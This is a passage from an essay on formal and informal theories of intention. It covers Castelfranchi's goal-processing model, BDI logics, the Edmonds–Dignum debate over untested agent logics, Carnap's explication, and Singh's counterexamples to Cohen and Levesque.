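They call the outcome the target and the action the vehicle. There has to be an action, though at first it can be as vague as "do something about it". They cite the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who thought that intending *that* something be the case is a practical commitment only because of its connection with intending *to do* something. Castelfranchi gives the example of someone who says he intends that John go to Naples. Since John makes his own decisions, the speaker means that he intends to bring it about that John goes.

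Bratman put intentions on a par with beliefs and desires. Paglieri and Castelfranchi call this an atomic view and their own a molecular one. They accept that intentions exist and matter, but they think one should be able to explain an intention's special features by how its parts fit together. Bratman had called plans "intentions writ large", but Paglieri and Castelfranchi prefer to call intentions "plans writ small", since even the simplest intention has a means and an end.

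*Intentions as Complex Entities* attributes the many senses of "intention" partly to researchers studying different aspects of one complicated thing. If so, some theories that seem to contradict each other are compatible. This is probably the best kind of argument for analysing intentions before formalising them, since two logics of intention could also disagree merely because they formalise different aspects.

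Paglieri and Castelfranchi say that the molecular theory accounts for everything Bratman wanted, including the way existing intentions rule out conflicting ones. But their definition of a chosen goal allows someone to have chosen two goals that she can't achieve together, which they surely didn't want. Suppose the club runs its course on both Tuesdays and Thursdays, and Anna can attend only one and likes them equally. She prefers nothing to either course, so by the definition neither blocks the other, and she can have chosen both.

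Bratman used a case like this against Davidson, to show that settling on an option is more than judging it best. A later list of conditions from Castelfranchi avoids the problem by requiring that the agent has decided to pursue the goal and that the goal is consistent with her other intentions. Bratman could reply that deciding, in this sense, is simply forming an intention. The theory would then be using intention as one of the components from which it constructs intention.

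Persistence raises a similar difficulty, because the definition of an intention doesn't mention it. If Anna comes to prefer a pottery class that clashes with rowing, rowing is no longer a chosen goal, so she no longer intends to row. Paglieri and Castelfranchi could answer that people don't keep reconsidering the beliefs behind their intentions. As long as Anna never compares rowing with pottery, she forms no belief that would stop rowing from being her chosen goal. This answer would fit Bratman's theatregoer, who watches the play without reopening the question.

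However, this answer only moves the problem, because we would still have to explain why she doesn't make the comparison. Paglieri and Castelfranchi claim that their theory accounts for the inertia of intentions, but they also list commitment and inertia among the problems they still have to work on. Castelfranchi's later list just adds that choosing a goal brings a commitment. Cohen and Levesque did much the same by writing persistence into their definition, as did Rao and Georgeff by adding it as an axiom.

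### Intentions without desires

The rowing club asks Anna to help paint the boathouse. She has no desire to, but she agrees and puts it in her diary, so she now intends to do it. In *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, Castelfranchi (2014) argues that an intention like this need not originate in a desire, because desires are only one kind of goal. He explains that desires come from within and are usually pleasant to think about, whereas duties and norms come from other people. In *For a science of layered mechanisms*, he calls making desire the basic motivational category a "wrong choice".

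This disagreement is about more than a word, though one could object that Anna must have had some desire to paint the boathouse if "desire" covers anything that moves a person to act. Under that broad definition, the claim that intentions come from desires is nearly trivial, and it hides a difference in how people behave.

Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, describes what happens when one agent adopts another's goal. Anna has the goal of painting the boathouse because she believes the club has it, and she keeps it only as long as she believes this. If the club decides to hire a painter, she will be glad to stay at home. If she had wanted to paint the boathouse for her own pleasure, the decision would have disappointed her, and she might have offered to paint something else.

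Castelfranchi's formula for this makes Anna's goal relative to her belief about the club's goal. This belief plays much the same role as the reason *q* that Cohen and Levesque attach to a persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque's logic can therefore represent adopted goals quite well, once someone has identified them as a kind of goal.

*Intentions in the Light of Goals* also distinguishes two kinds of failure, which correspond to the two layers of an intention. Anna might oversleep and miss the rowing course, and so fail to do what she intended. Or she might attend every session and still be unable to row. She might also miss the course but learn to row from a cousin on holiday. What she should do next depends on the kind of failure. If she overslept, her plan may have been good, and she needs a way to wake up on time. If she attended and learned nothing, she should stop believing that this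 course is a way to learn to row.

### What BDI logics leave out

Paglieri and Castelfranchi complain that the BDI tradition recognises too few connections between beliefs and goals. In that tradition, beliefs link means to ends and stop a rational agent from intending what she thinks is already true or impossible. These roles cover much of the evaluation of goals and part of their checking, but they leave out the beliefs that trigger a goal and those about its cost, value and urgency. The tradition also does not explain how a desire turns into an intention.

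Two more recent accounts of how agents form intentions still have no obvious place for a duty that the agent never wanted. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a standard cycle in which the agent generates desires, then keeps the realistic and achievable ones as intentions. In an example from *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a desire to pay someone leads to an intention that fulfils the desire.

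The complaint is less fair to some logics than to others. Paglieri and Castelfranchi say that BDI treats intention as primitive. That is true of Rao and Georgeff's logic, but Cohen and Levesque's defines intention from beliefs and goals, much as Paglieri and Castelfranchi do themselves. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending a result already includes both a result and some course of action that produces it. The GOAL operators of these logics also don't specify where a goal came from, so they can represent both Anna's duty to paint and her wish to row, but the logics have no way to distinguish the two.

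A logician could also say that a logic of intention need not explain how intentions arise, just as a logic of belief need not explain how people see. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to state what a rational agent's attitudes must be like at one moment, but it works less well for a robot that has to explain itself. If the robot has only desires and intentions, it can report only whether a desire became an intention. With four stages, it can say that it dropped a goal because pursuing it would take too many resources, or because it had no way to carry it out.

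### Did the analysis come first?

Paglieri and Castelfranchi leave several questions about their model open. They ask whether the stages come in the right order, since people sometimes plan before they deliberate. They suspect that the processes run in parallel and that the sequence is a reconstruction of what emerges. They also ask whether emotions can activate goals, and whether an agent needs beliefs about the value of her goals when she could simply have preferences. Castelfranchi later says that many preferences do not rest on reasons, and that a felt need or emotion can change the weight of a goal. This is hard to reconcile with his and Paglieri's principle that nobody can prefer a goal without suitable beliefs.

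They found these problems by thinking about examples, without a formal semantics, which suggests that much clarification can come before any logic. Still, their semi-logical definitions make other problems much easier to find. For example, Anna's two equally good evenings cause no trouble in the description of deliberation, where she simply picks one. The flaw appears only when one applies the definition word by word.

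There is also a mismatch about means-end beliefs. In the account of the stages, these beliefs enter at the checking stage, after the agent has chosen. But the definition of a future-directed intention requires one, even though it requires only that the goals be chosen. A third mismatch concerns the condition that a goal should not be impossible. Under the definition, Anna must not *believe* that rowing is impossible. In Castelfranchi's later lists, she must have *evaluated* it as not impossible, which sounds more like having an opinion. If she hears a rumour that the club is about to close, she may meet the first, weaker condition but not the second.

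Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues (2019) turned the model into a full formalism in *Argumentation-based intention formation process*, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. In their version, the agent constructs arguments for and against letting a goal pass each stage, and works out which arguments survive the attacks on them.

Their example is a robot searching a disaster area. It finds a man with a broken bone and has two arguments that he is severely injured (one is that the fracture is open) and one that he isn't (the bone is in his arm). Because more arguments support severe injury, it activates the goal of taking him to hospital. Meanwhile, another robot has asked for help elsewhere. The first robot has 85 units of energy, which isn't enough for both the hospital trip (65) and the other trip (30). It chooses the hospital, which has an importance of 0.9 against 0.7 for the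 other trip. It then checks that the conditions for its plan hold, and sets off. Since it records the arguments at each stage, it can explain afterwards why it didn't help the other robot.

To notice the conflict, the robot has to know how much energy each plan would use, so it has to look for plans during deliberation. A goal without a plan does not advance. Paglieri and Castelfranchi had already wondered whether planning might come before deliberation, and Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues found a reason why some planning must come first.

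They also had to decide things that the informal theory doesn't mention. They added a "sleeping" state for goals that nothing has activated yet, and rules for moving a goal back to an earlier stage when the robot learns something new. The robot also cancels any goal that stays too long at one stage, because a chosen goal may be holding resources that other goals need. This rule is sensible for a robot but would be strange for people, who can spend years wanting to learn to row.

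The formalism also loses something by treating an intention as a goal that has passed all the stages and keeping plans in a separate store. Paglieri and Castelfranchi explicitly deny that a goal at a certain stage is an intention by itself, because an intention also needs a chosen action. Herzig and Lorini (2009) make a similar change in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, a course on logics of belief and intention. They list the four stages but speak of "desires" throughout and label the chosen desire an intention. They then formalise a revised version of Cohen and Levesque's theory. In both cases, the formalisers had an informal analysis available but used only part of it.

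So I doubt that anyone could have finished the clarification before starting on the formalisation.

Waiting would also have had a drawback. In 2006, Paglieri and Castelfranchi themselves equated active goals with desires, and a logician who formalised their theory then would have built in something close to the choice that Castelfranchi now calls wrong. Castelfranchi does not oppose formal work, and in *For a science of layered mechanisms* he says there is no alternative to computational modelling.

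Their case is much stronger if it claims only that somebody should examine the categories before building a logic on them. Deriving consequences can expose a definition that lets Anna choose both evenings, but it is much less likely to expose a missing category. If a logician writes Anna's duty to paint the boathouse as a desire, no contradiction will follow. To see the mistake, one has to ask why she would be relieved to hear that the club had hired a painter.

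## The case that untested logic is premature, and the logicians' reply

A logician could examine the categories as carefully as Castelfranchi would like and still produce a logic nobody has a use for. Bruce Edmonds, who works on computer simulations of social systems, made this complaint in 2002 at RASTA, a workshop on regulated agent-based social systems. Dignum, Edmonds and Sonenberg (2004), in *The Use of Logic in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, recall that he attacked "empty formal logic papers without any results", while Rosaria Conte defended them as attempts to construct a much-needed social theory. In 2004, the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* published Edmonds's written argument, a reply by Frank Dignum and Liz Sonenberg, and Edmonds's answer to them.

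### A simulation that nobody runs

Edmonds compares a logic that nobody uses to a simulation that nobody runs. He makes the same complaint about papers that only extend an old logic to cover a few more examples.

Edmonds would accept a logic that succeeds either as mathematics or as a tool. A logic succeeds as mathematics if it has substantial theorems. A tool for designing multi-agent systems needs evidence that somebody can design a working system with it, and a tool for understanding them needs a successful prediction or a credible explanation. He wants reviewers to reject papers that offer none of these.

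Edmonds thinks it proves very little to show what a new logic can express, though authors often defend their logics this way. Whitehead and Russell showed that ordinary predicate logic is enough to formalise set theory, arithmetic and much other mathematics. General systems like this can express whatever a new logic can, though perhaps very clumsily. Similarly, a programmer could in principle write any program for a Turing machine (a very simple computer used in mathematical proofs), but nobody would want to. The case for a new logic must therefore be that it makes some work easier, and people find out whether it does by using it for that work.

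He also thinks a badly chosen logic does harm. Every formal system makes some theories easy to build and others awkward. Once researchers are used to a system, it affects what evidence they look for, and they have trouble fitting in other kinds of models.

One might object that many mathematical systems had no use at first but later proved very useful. Edmonds replies that in the past there were few systems and they were hard to try out, so people had to choose between them mostly on general grounds. Today there are too many systems, and cheap computing makes it fairly easy to test one on relevant cases. He has no objection to purely conceptual systems in philosophy or pure mathematics. But an author who presents one to people who build agents implies that it is relevant to them, and should show that it is.

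Some logicians have had similar worries about their own field. In *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, Leora Morgenstern complains of "much churning out of new theories" about action and change in AI, with little attempt to analyse those theories.

### Why Edmonds doesn't want more conceptual analysis

Like Castelfranchi, Edmonds thinks the logicians went wrong at the start, but he distrusts conceptual analysis at least as much as unused logic. He describes how philosophers propose a thesis, find a case where it fails, and add a caveat or make the thesis more general. After enough rounds, their principles are very general and no longer relevant to anything. The principles still seem relevant because the "ghosts" of the original concepts survive as labels on the symbols.

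Edmonds doesn't discuss the persistent goal, but its development fits his description rather well. To make their agents less fanatical, Cohen and Levesque let them give up a goal for a further reason *q*, which can be anything. It is now hard to refute the definition with a case of someone giving up a goal, because one can nearly always choose a *q* to fit. But the definition also predicts very little until somebody finds out which reasons people or programs act on.

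Paglieri and Castelfranchi's stages of goal processing are open to the same complaint, since they too rest largely on intuition and invented examples. Researchers could find out whether people plan before they deliberate by observing them. Edmonds recommends collecting data and describing particular systems in detail, then building more abstract models that can be traced back to the detailed ones. He expects to find hundreds of "species" of multi-agent system, and thinks studying them will be more like biology than physics.

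I think Edmonds underrates how well invented examples can refute a general claim. Most people will recognise the case of Anna, who agrees to paint the boathouse out of duty and without any desire to, and they don't need an experiment to conclude that some intentions don't start from desires, at least in the narrow sense of "desire". We can't learn from the example how common such intentions are or what goes on in Anna's head, and for those questions Edmonds's advice is good.

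### The overdrawn customer

Dignum and Sonenberg wrote their reply as a dialogue. Dignum begins with a problem from his doctoral research on databases that have to obey constraints. The systems of the time checked whether the stored facts were consistent with the constraints. If a fact violated a constraint, the two were inconsistent, and anything follows from an inconsistency, including that every customer is a millionaire. The system became useless and had to halt.

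A bank can avoid some violations by refusing a withdrawal. But suppose it lets customers be at most $100 overdrawn and charges monthly interest on the overdraft. If a customer who is exactly $100 overdrawn owes interest, deducting it from the account makes the overdraft exceed the limit, and not deducting it leaves the interest unpaid. The system can't make the customer deposit more money.

Dignum found a solution in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, where O*p* means "it ought to be the case that *p*". In the usual semantics, O*p* is true when *p* is true in every ideal world, and the actual world needn't be ideal. So O*p* and ¬*p* can both be true, although *p* and ¬*p* cannot. With the constraints written this way, an unpaid debt puts the database in a non-ideal state without making it inconsistent. The designer can then specify what should happen next, such as contacting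 the customer for payment.

Dignum and Sonenberg agree that he didn't need deontic logic for this, because ordinary predicate logic could have expressed the same thing. But predicate logic would not have given him the concepts of a violation and an ideal state that helped him solve the problem. They accept Edmonds's view that choosing a logic is a practical matter, and argue that a suitable logic makes the modeller's work easier.

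The logic was also too coarse. It could express that something was wrong, but Dignum wanted to know which constraint the customer had broken and whether it had happened more than once. That would require an extension with several kinds of non-ideal state. Dignum says that an existing logic very often covers most of a problem, and someone has to work on the logic to cover the rest. So a paper that only extends a logic may be a response to a practical problem, but readers can't tell unless the author describes the problem.

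Dignum claims a less direct benefit from the paradoxes of deontic logic. In standard deontic logic, for instance, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, because "post or burn" is true in every world where "post" is. Dignum didn't solve such paradoxes, but he says he learned from these difficulties what would be hard when he moved on to multi-agent systems, such as balancing social rules against an agent's autonomy, or describing a procedure without knowing in advance every situation in which someone will follow it.

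He also helped to analyse the rules that auditors use to check trade procedures. He and his colleagues wanted to know which paper documents a company could drop when it started trading electronically. They used a logic with knowledge operators to trace the rules back to a few principles, such as that both parties should know equally well how far the transaction has progressed, and that neither can later deny knowing it. An electronic procedure can then replace a document if it serves the same purpose.

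These are fairly good examples of useful logic, but they don't conflict with Edmonds's position. The database and the trade procedures are applications, so they pass his test. They also concern obligation and knowledge rather than goals, so a logic of goals could still be useless.

### Desires and goals

Dignum and Sonenberg's remaining example does concern goals. With David Kinny, they had argued that traditional agent architectures are at a disadvantage because they don't distinguish desires from goals. This matters most in open systems, where agents built by different people must cooperate and compete. In such a system, an agent's desires are only one source of its goals. Other sources can include promises, contracts, obligations imposed by the rules of the interaction, and general norms, which make the agent's behaviour easier for others to predict. A designer has to decide how all these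 sources together determine the agent's goals.

The researchers first described their intuitions informally and then used logic, "albeit tentatively", to make them more precise and to focus further analysis. They had only a conceptual analysis, not a working system. Dignum and Sonenberg think the work was useful anyway. They worry that people who only build programs will add obligations and emotions to agents in an increasingly ad hoc way, and that the only record of the reasoning behind a design will be how the program runs.

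In this example, the conceptual analysis came before the logic, much as Castelfranchi would wish. But Dignum and Sonenberg don't describe anything the logic revealed that the informal description had missed. Edmonds could therefore accept that the distinction is valuable and still ask what the formulas added.

### What logic is too early for

Dignum and Sonenberg concede that logic "seems premature" for social simulation. Researchers in that field want to put many agents together and see how the society behaves. Their agents need to learn and adapt, and the researchers can state general theses about the society's behaviour only after many experiments.

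Dignum and Sonenberg defend the use of logic for systems designed for a definite task, such as managing a company's workflow or business transactions. The designers may want to prove that such a system will always finish correctly. Dignum and Sonenberg also argue that they need not wait for a finished program before examining the logic. Engineers check a specification against the requirements long before the system is complete, and one can check a formal model for mistakes in the same way.

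The concession may apply to more than they intended. Cohen and Levesque wanted their logic to approximate a theory of human action as well as to specify artificial agents. If a logic of how people behave in groups has to wait for evidence, it seems that a logic of how one person forms and drops intentions should too. A logician could avoid this by claiming to describe only how a rational person *should* plan, as Bratman largely does. But then the logic needs to allow for people who plan badly, and the two main BDI logics don't allow for inconsistent goals.

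Dignum and Sonenberg add that simulation also has a weakness, because it is often unclear whether a result is an interesting phenomenon or simply a consequence of how somebody set up the model. They adapt a slogan from Yoav Shoham and Steve Cousins, whose survey of logics of mental attitudes appeared in Lakemeyer and Nebel's *Foundations of knowledge representation and reasoning* (1994). The original slogan, "No notation without exploitation", means that anyone who introduces a notation should put it to use. Dignum and Sonenberg's version is "No experimentation without explanation". In *Comments on "A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS"*, Edmonds agrees for published work, and adds that no explanation should be published without experimentation either.

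### Was BDI logic popular for good reasons?

The two sides disagree most about whether unused logics do any harm. Dignum and Sonenberg think BDI logic has had "a great positive impact", partly because its shortcomings led other researchers to develop the agent logic KARO, which became the basis for the programming language 3APL. Many groups also built agent platforms without drawing on BDI theory, so the logic can't have been much of an obstacle.

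Edmonds answers that BDI logics became popular without substantial evidence that they helped to solve real problems. As he sees it, the properties of the logics were not essential even to the programming systems advertised as BDI, such as dMARS. Programmers used beliefs, desires and intentions as a loose analogy, and researchers wrote many papers that only appeared to be about BDI agents. He suspects that this wasted a lot of time, but admits that nobody will ever be able to settle this.

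Edmonds had already argued against one such logic in more detail. His *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2002) reviews Michael Wooldridge's textbook of the same name, which presents a BDI logic called LORA. He calls the book an excellent introduction but finds few proofs in it, all of them simple consequences of the definitions, and no useful results about how agents behave. He reports that Wooldridge himself rules out using LORA to specify, verify or implement any system large enough for real problems. Edmonds also objects that the book reduces goals to descriptions of desirable states.

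His best point is about validation, or checking that the framework fits real agents. Wooldridge admits that this is difficult, then presents BDI logics as powerful tools that will help. But stating a theory precisely doesn't test it, and at most clarifies what a test would have to look for.

Other reviewers were milder. Metapsychology's reviewer of *Reasoning About Rational Agents* remarked that the book's simplifications need not trouble readers already interested in formal approaches, though philosophers and psychologists may find more to dispute. Another reviewer noted that, according to the book, engineers have successfully used its methods in the control system of a space probe, but that the sections headed "Case Study" remain fairly general.

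The two main BDI logics do somewhat better than LORA does in Edmonds's account. Cohen and Levesque, and Rao and Georgeff, proved theorems about when commitment leads to success, although Rao and Georgeff admitted that some of theirs establish little. Cohen and Levesque's logic began as groundwork for a theory of speech acts, and other researchers later used it to analyse conflict and cooperation in dialogue, according to a survey of agent theories (section *Cohen and Levesque*). All this is more than an unrun simulation, but the later uses were further theories, and Edmonds was asking for evidence from real systems.

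Dignum and Sonenberg's own work gives Edmonds some support on the question of harm. In 2002, about fifteen years after the first BDI programs, they were still pointing out that traditional architectures confused desires with goals. But they noticed the problem while working within the BDI tradition, and were able to propose a repair. It seems that a poor choice of categories can slow researchers down without preventing them from correcting it.

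### Time, semantics and numbers

One of Edmonds's specific objections is that almost all logics of goals and action, including BDI logics, have no explicit element of time. His example is someone who says "I want to go for a walk tomorrow" and cancels a meeting that would get in the way. Without time, he argues, a logician has to express the wish, the cancellation and the walk as statements about a single moment.

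This is wrong about both of the main BDI logics. Cohen and Levesque's logic has operators for what happens next and what is true later, and Rao and Georgeff's gives every world a branching future. Cohen and Levesque's logic can even represent part of his example. In it, a walker who believes that the walk and the meeting conflict can't intend both, for the same reason that Anna can't intend both to catch the 6.10 and to stay at work until seven.

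But the logic doesn't imply that she cancels the meeting, and on this point a weaker form of the charge still holds. Edmonds wants to model how people change their minds, for example by weighing the consequences of breaking a social norm. Both logics allow an agent's intentions to change over time, but neither represents this weighing.

He is also wrong if he means that BDI logics have no formal semantics, since both logics define exactly when a sentence about belief or intention is true. The charge may fit some of the papers he heard at the workshop better. However, he also describes a semantics he would find useful, whose models are the possible histories of a multi-agent system. One could then check whether a formula is true of that system. Rao and Georgeff's worlds have a suitable structure for this, but their semantics doesn't specify which states of a program count as believing something.

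Edmonds's complaint about numbers is more successful. He says that almost all multi-agent systems use them, yet most of the proposed logics don't allow for arithmetic. The rescue robot in Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' example had to work out whether it had enough energy for two trips, and neither of the main BDI logics includes a way to calculate this. Edmonds guesses that logicians leave arithmetic out because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, once it is included, no method of proof can establish all the truths. He replies that nobody is going to prove everything about a multi-agent system anyway. His complaint is a good reason to add numbers to a logic of intention, but it doesn't show that the logic misdescribes intention.

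### Haggling, and a choice between coffee and tea

In another paper the journal invited on the dispute, *Reasoning About Other Agents*, Reich (2004) recommends logic specifically for modelling how agents reason about each other's reasoning. Two haggling sessions illustrate such reasoning. In both, the seller asks $500 and the buyer offers $300. In the first, the seller drops to $350, the buyer repeats the $300 offer, and the seller accepts. In the second, the seller drops only to $450, the buyer goes up to $320, and the seller accepts. A natural explanation is that the first buyer inferred from the large drop how keen the seller was. A careful seller would foresee that inference.

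Two models can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different mechanisms, so Reich looks beyond expressive power and asks how easily a researcher can understand, change and run a model. This largely meets Edmonds's demand that the reasons for using logic be practical. But Reich deliberately leaves out realism as a criterion, so even a result in favour of logic would not show whether people reason that way.

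Fasli (2004), in *Formal Systems ∧ Agent-Based Social Simulation = ⊥?*, explains that there are so many agent logics because researchers disagree about which mental attitudes an agent has and how these affect one another, so they have to try different combinations. Some of the resulting theories may be complementary, but researchers can only merge them if they have access to each other's work. This is a reason to publish at least some logics before anyone has tested them. Fasli would then use a logic as the specification for a simulation, run the simulation, and revise the logic if the agents behave badly.

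Fasli illustrates her own logic with John, a doctoral student who plays football on Sundays. On Friday his supervisor, Sandy, tells him to finish a paper by Monday and threatens to hold up his progress if he doesn't. John would rather write the paper than play, and would rather have the team exclude him than have Sandy hold him back, so he tells the team he isn't coming. Fasli admits that the logic gives only a static description, which is why she has to supply "On Friday morning" in English. She also says Edmonds's criteria would rule her paper out.

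Her rule for preference (with PREF for "prefers … to …") shows what a few inferences can do:

PREF(*p*, *r*) → BEL (optional ◇*p*) ∧ ¬BEL (optional ◇*r*)

In words, an agent who prefers *p* to *r* believes that *p* is an option and doesn't believe that *r* is. Fasli is thinking of cases like a choice between coffee and tea, where one can't have both, but the formula doesn't represent having both. It implies that a guest who prefers coffee to tea doesn't believe that she could have tea.

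The rule has worse consequences for John. He prefers exclusion from the team to having Sandy hold him back, so the rule implies that he doesn't believe Sandy could hold him back, even though that threat was his reason for missing the match. The rule also undermines what Fasli calls a reliable commitment, which an agent keeps as long as it believes it can still do what it promised. As soon as John prefers writing the paper to playing, he no longer believes playing is an option, so he may drop his "reliable" commitment to the team.

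Fasli takes this last step herself to explain why John drops his commitment to the team, and she doesn't treat it as a problem. She doesn't apply the rule to Sandy's threat, where the result is plainly wrong. Finding the mistake took two short derivations from the written rule, with no simulation or data. Those derivations would have been much harder to make from the English sentence "John would rather write the paper".

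## The case that formalising is a way of clarifying

The problem with Fasli's rule for preference became clear only when one applied it to a second example. In the 1940s and 1950s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, gave a general argument for writing such rules down. He thought philosophers should often replace a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose better, which he called explication.

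### Replacing a vague concept

De Benedetto (2023) quotes Carnap's account of the procedure. It begins informally, with explanations and examples that make the vague concept as clear as possible. The philosopher then constructs an exact concept, and people use it where the old one caused trouble. Carnap judges the replacement by four criteria:

- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though the two may differ considerably.
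- *Exactness*: explicit rules, such as a definition, govern its use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state many general laws, or to prove many theorems if it is a logical concept.
- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other criteria permit.

His example is the word "fish", which once covered almost anything that swims. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales. They could have chosen a concept closer to the everyday word, but the narrower one let them state more laws.

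Carnap and Castelfranchi both want people to examine a concept informally before formalising it, but they differ about how far that examination should go. Castelfranchi wants to know what an intention consists of and how it arises. Carnap thinks people can stop once they understand one another well enough to know which concept they are replacing.

P. F. Strawson, a philosopher who studied ordinary language, objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one changes the subject. For example, if Anna's sister asks whether Anna ever really meant to come on Friday, a logician who replies that Anna had no persistent goal has answered a different question.

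Carnap replied that the ordinary concept created the puzzles, and that people can solve them by using the new concept instead. De Benedetto explains that Carnap took exactness to be relative to a task, so a replacement has to be better for some particular purpose. This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to specify a robot, but a weaker one for Cohen and Levesque, who also want to approximate a theory of human action and so have to get ordinary intentions roughly right. Creel avoids the difficulty by proposing his version of their logic only for designing artificial agents.

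Later philosophers have found a tension between Carnap's criteria of similarity and fruitfulness. A formal concept has to resemble the old one to count as a version of it, but if the two matched perfectly, people would learn nothing new from the formal one. Fruitfulness therefore seems to depend on some mismatch, and Carnap doesn't explain how much is too much.

The early history of logic is an example. In the debates of Plato's Academy, speakers argued from analogies and examples as well as by strict deduction. Aristotle's definition of a deduction included only arguments whose conclusions follow necessarily. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises, all made up of statements like "All A are B". Each step made the remaining arguments easier to check but left others out.

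When a definition of intention has a surprising consequence, the logician may have discovered something about intention or distorted the concept. To find out which, somebody has to check the consequence against ordinary cases.

Some evidence from psychology suggests that following a formula can correct people's judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical rules. In a typical study, counsellors predicted students' grades after a 45-minute interview, and they also had test results and a personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

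Meehl's result doesn't transfer directly, because nobody can check a definition of intention against next year's grades. But deriving consequences from a written rule has a similar effect, because it restricts people to what the author wrote. When they simply read that John would rather write his paper than play football, they fill in whatever the author probably meant.

### The persistent goal by Carnap's criteria

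Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal is a fairly typical explication. It replaces the vague concept of commitment, which Bratman had already described at length in prose, with the exact concept of a goal that the agent keeps at least until she believes it is achieved or impossible.

The formal definition is very exact, since the formula is either true or false once somebody has specified the possible worlds. How useful this is depends on the task. An engineer with the full log of a robot's run can check whether the robot gave up a goal too early. A robot that has to report its commitments now can't use the definition in the same way, because the definition refers to what the robot will do later.

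The result on similarity is mixed. The definition is too narrow because it excludes commitments to keep things as they are. If Anna doesn't smoke and is committed to staying that way, she can't have the persistent goal of being a non-smoker, because she believes she already is one. The definition is also too broad. On a grey morning, Anna might choose only futures in which the sun comes out, and keep choosing them until it does. She would then have a persistent goal that the sun is shining, although she can do nothing about it and nobody would call her committed.

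The concept has been fruitful. Logicians have used it in theories of joint intention and speech acts. It also has some sensible consequences. For example, Anna can be committed to being in Rome someday and in Oslo someday without being committed to being in both at once. Creel thinks a model of this kind succeeds mainly by motivating new applications, and lists an industrial robotics project among those that drew on the theory.

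The critics and defenders disagree about simplicity because they measure it differently. Creel counts the theory's basic operators, which are few. Singh, in *Intentions*, looks at how deeply the definitions are nested, and calls the theory the most complicated of those he reviews. To understand what it means for Anna to intend to board the 6.10, a reader has to work through the definitions of a persistent goal, then an achievement goal, then "later". Carnap gave simplicity the least weight, so it probably matters less here than the definition's mixed record on similarity.

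### Helmut Kohl on Everest

Munindar Singh published his critique of Cohen and Levesque's logic in 1992, two years after their paper. Creel quotes Singh's main counterexamples and traces them to particular parts of the theory.

Singh gives himself the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then Germany's chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. He never comes to believe that Kohl won't get there, and whenever he believes that Kohl is there, he is right. The theorem *From persistence to eventualities* then implies that Kohl will reach the summit. Neither man has to act, and Kohl needn't know about the goal.

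This follows from the BEFORE clause in the definition of a persistent goal, together with the separate assumption that nobody keeps an unachieved goal forever. Singh must eventually drop the goal, and since he never thinks it hopeless, he must by then believe, correctly, that Kohl is on the summit.

A defender of the theorem could say that it doesn't mean Singh's goal makes Kohl climb the mountain. If Kohl stays at home, Singh will eventually drop the goal for some other reason, which means he never had a persistent goal. But then whether Singh is committed today depends on what Kohl does later, which is hardly better.

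The problem comes from the assumption that agents eventually give up their goals. Without it, Singh could keep his goal forever while Kohl stays in Germany. The definition would still imply that if Singh, who is always right about such things, gives up without ever having thought the goal hopeless, then Kohl got there. This is unobjectionable, since the only permitted reason left for giving up is that Singh learned of Kohl's arrival. Singh's *Combining Intentions and Know-How* makes the same criticism of Rao and Georgeff, who also assume that agents eventually give up their intentions. They don't define intention as a goal, so defining it as a persisting goal can't be the source of the problem.

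In prose, it sounds like common sense that committed people don't give up easily and that nobody keeps trying forever. Few readers would notice that these two parts of the theory can together guarantee success. Cohen and Levesque derived that consequence, and Singh then needed only a silly example to show what was wrong with it.

"Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence," Singh writes. His own theorem requires the agent to intend the result, know how to achieve it and act on the intention. Someone who intends to swim across a river won't succeed if he walks away from the bank, or if he only knows how to cross by the bridge. This is much more plausible, but Singh defines know-how so that an agent who uses it always succeeds. Yet he admits that he knows how to drive to work even though his car might break down or a bridge might collapse. He therefore suggests applying the definition only under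 normal conditions, but leaves open what counts as normal.

Creel repairs the theory differently. He replaces the assumption about giving up with a narrower one, that nobody intends a result forever, and adds a rule against endless postponement. If an agent intends a result and will give up the goal without first coming to think it hopeless, she must at some point believe that she is about to carry out a plan that achieves the result.

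As written, the rule misses the worst procrastinators, because it doesn't apply to someone who puts off a task forever without ever giving up the goal. Only the narrower assumption excludes such a person, and Creel admits that this assumption may lead to theorems like the one about persistence. Adding an assumption never removes a theorem in a logic of this kind, so the rule against postponement can't eliminate the problem, though Creel thinks it does. Readers can see both flaws in the formulas, whereas the names *No infinite persistence* and *No infinite deferral* make the repair sound complete.

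### Ringing the bell twice

Cohen and Levesque claim that an agent who intends to do one thing and then another also intends to do the first. Singh found a counterexample in their logic.

Suppose Anna has just rung her sister's doorbell on purpose. Nobody comes, so she means to ring again at once and then knock. Under the definition, she can intend to ring and then knock, but she can't intend to ring. To intend to ring is to have the persistent goal of having just rung deliberately. Like any achievement goal, this must be something she believes isn't yet true, but she believes she has just rung deliberately. Oddly, she could intend to ring if her first ring had been an accident or if she waited a moment.

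Deleting the clause BEL ¬*p*, the obvious source of the problem, wouldn't help, because GOAL (LATER *p*) also requires *p* to be false at present in every future she has chosen. Under the realism condition, these futures are all worlds that fit her beliefs, and in all of those she has just rung the bell.

Creel requires an agent to intend an action together with an outcome. Someone felling a tree can intend one stroke after another because each is meant to leave the trunk thinner. Since the logic cannot express "there is some outcome such that …", he adds sets of possible worlds to represent outcomes. In the version Creel published with Menzel and Ioerger in 2007, an agent rings an alarm a second time to warn the people within earshot at that moment. The three conclude that agents should not intend an action for its own sake.

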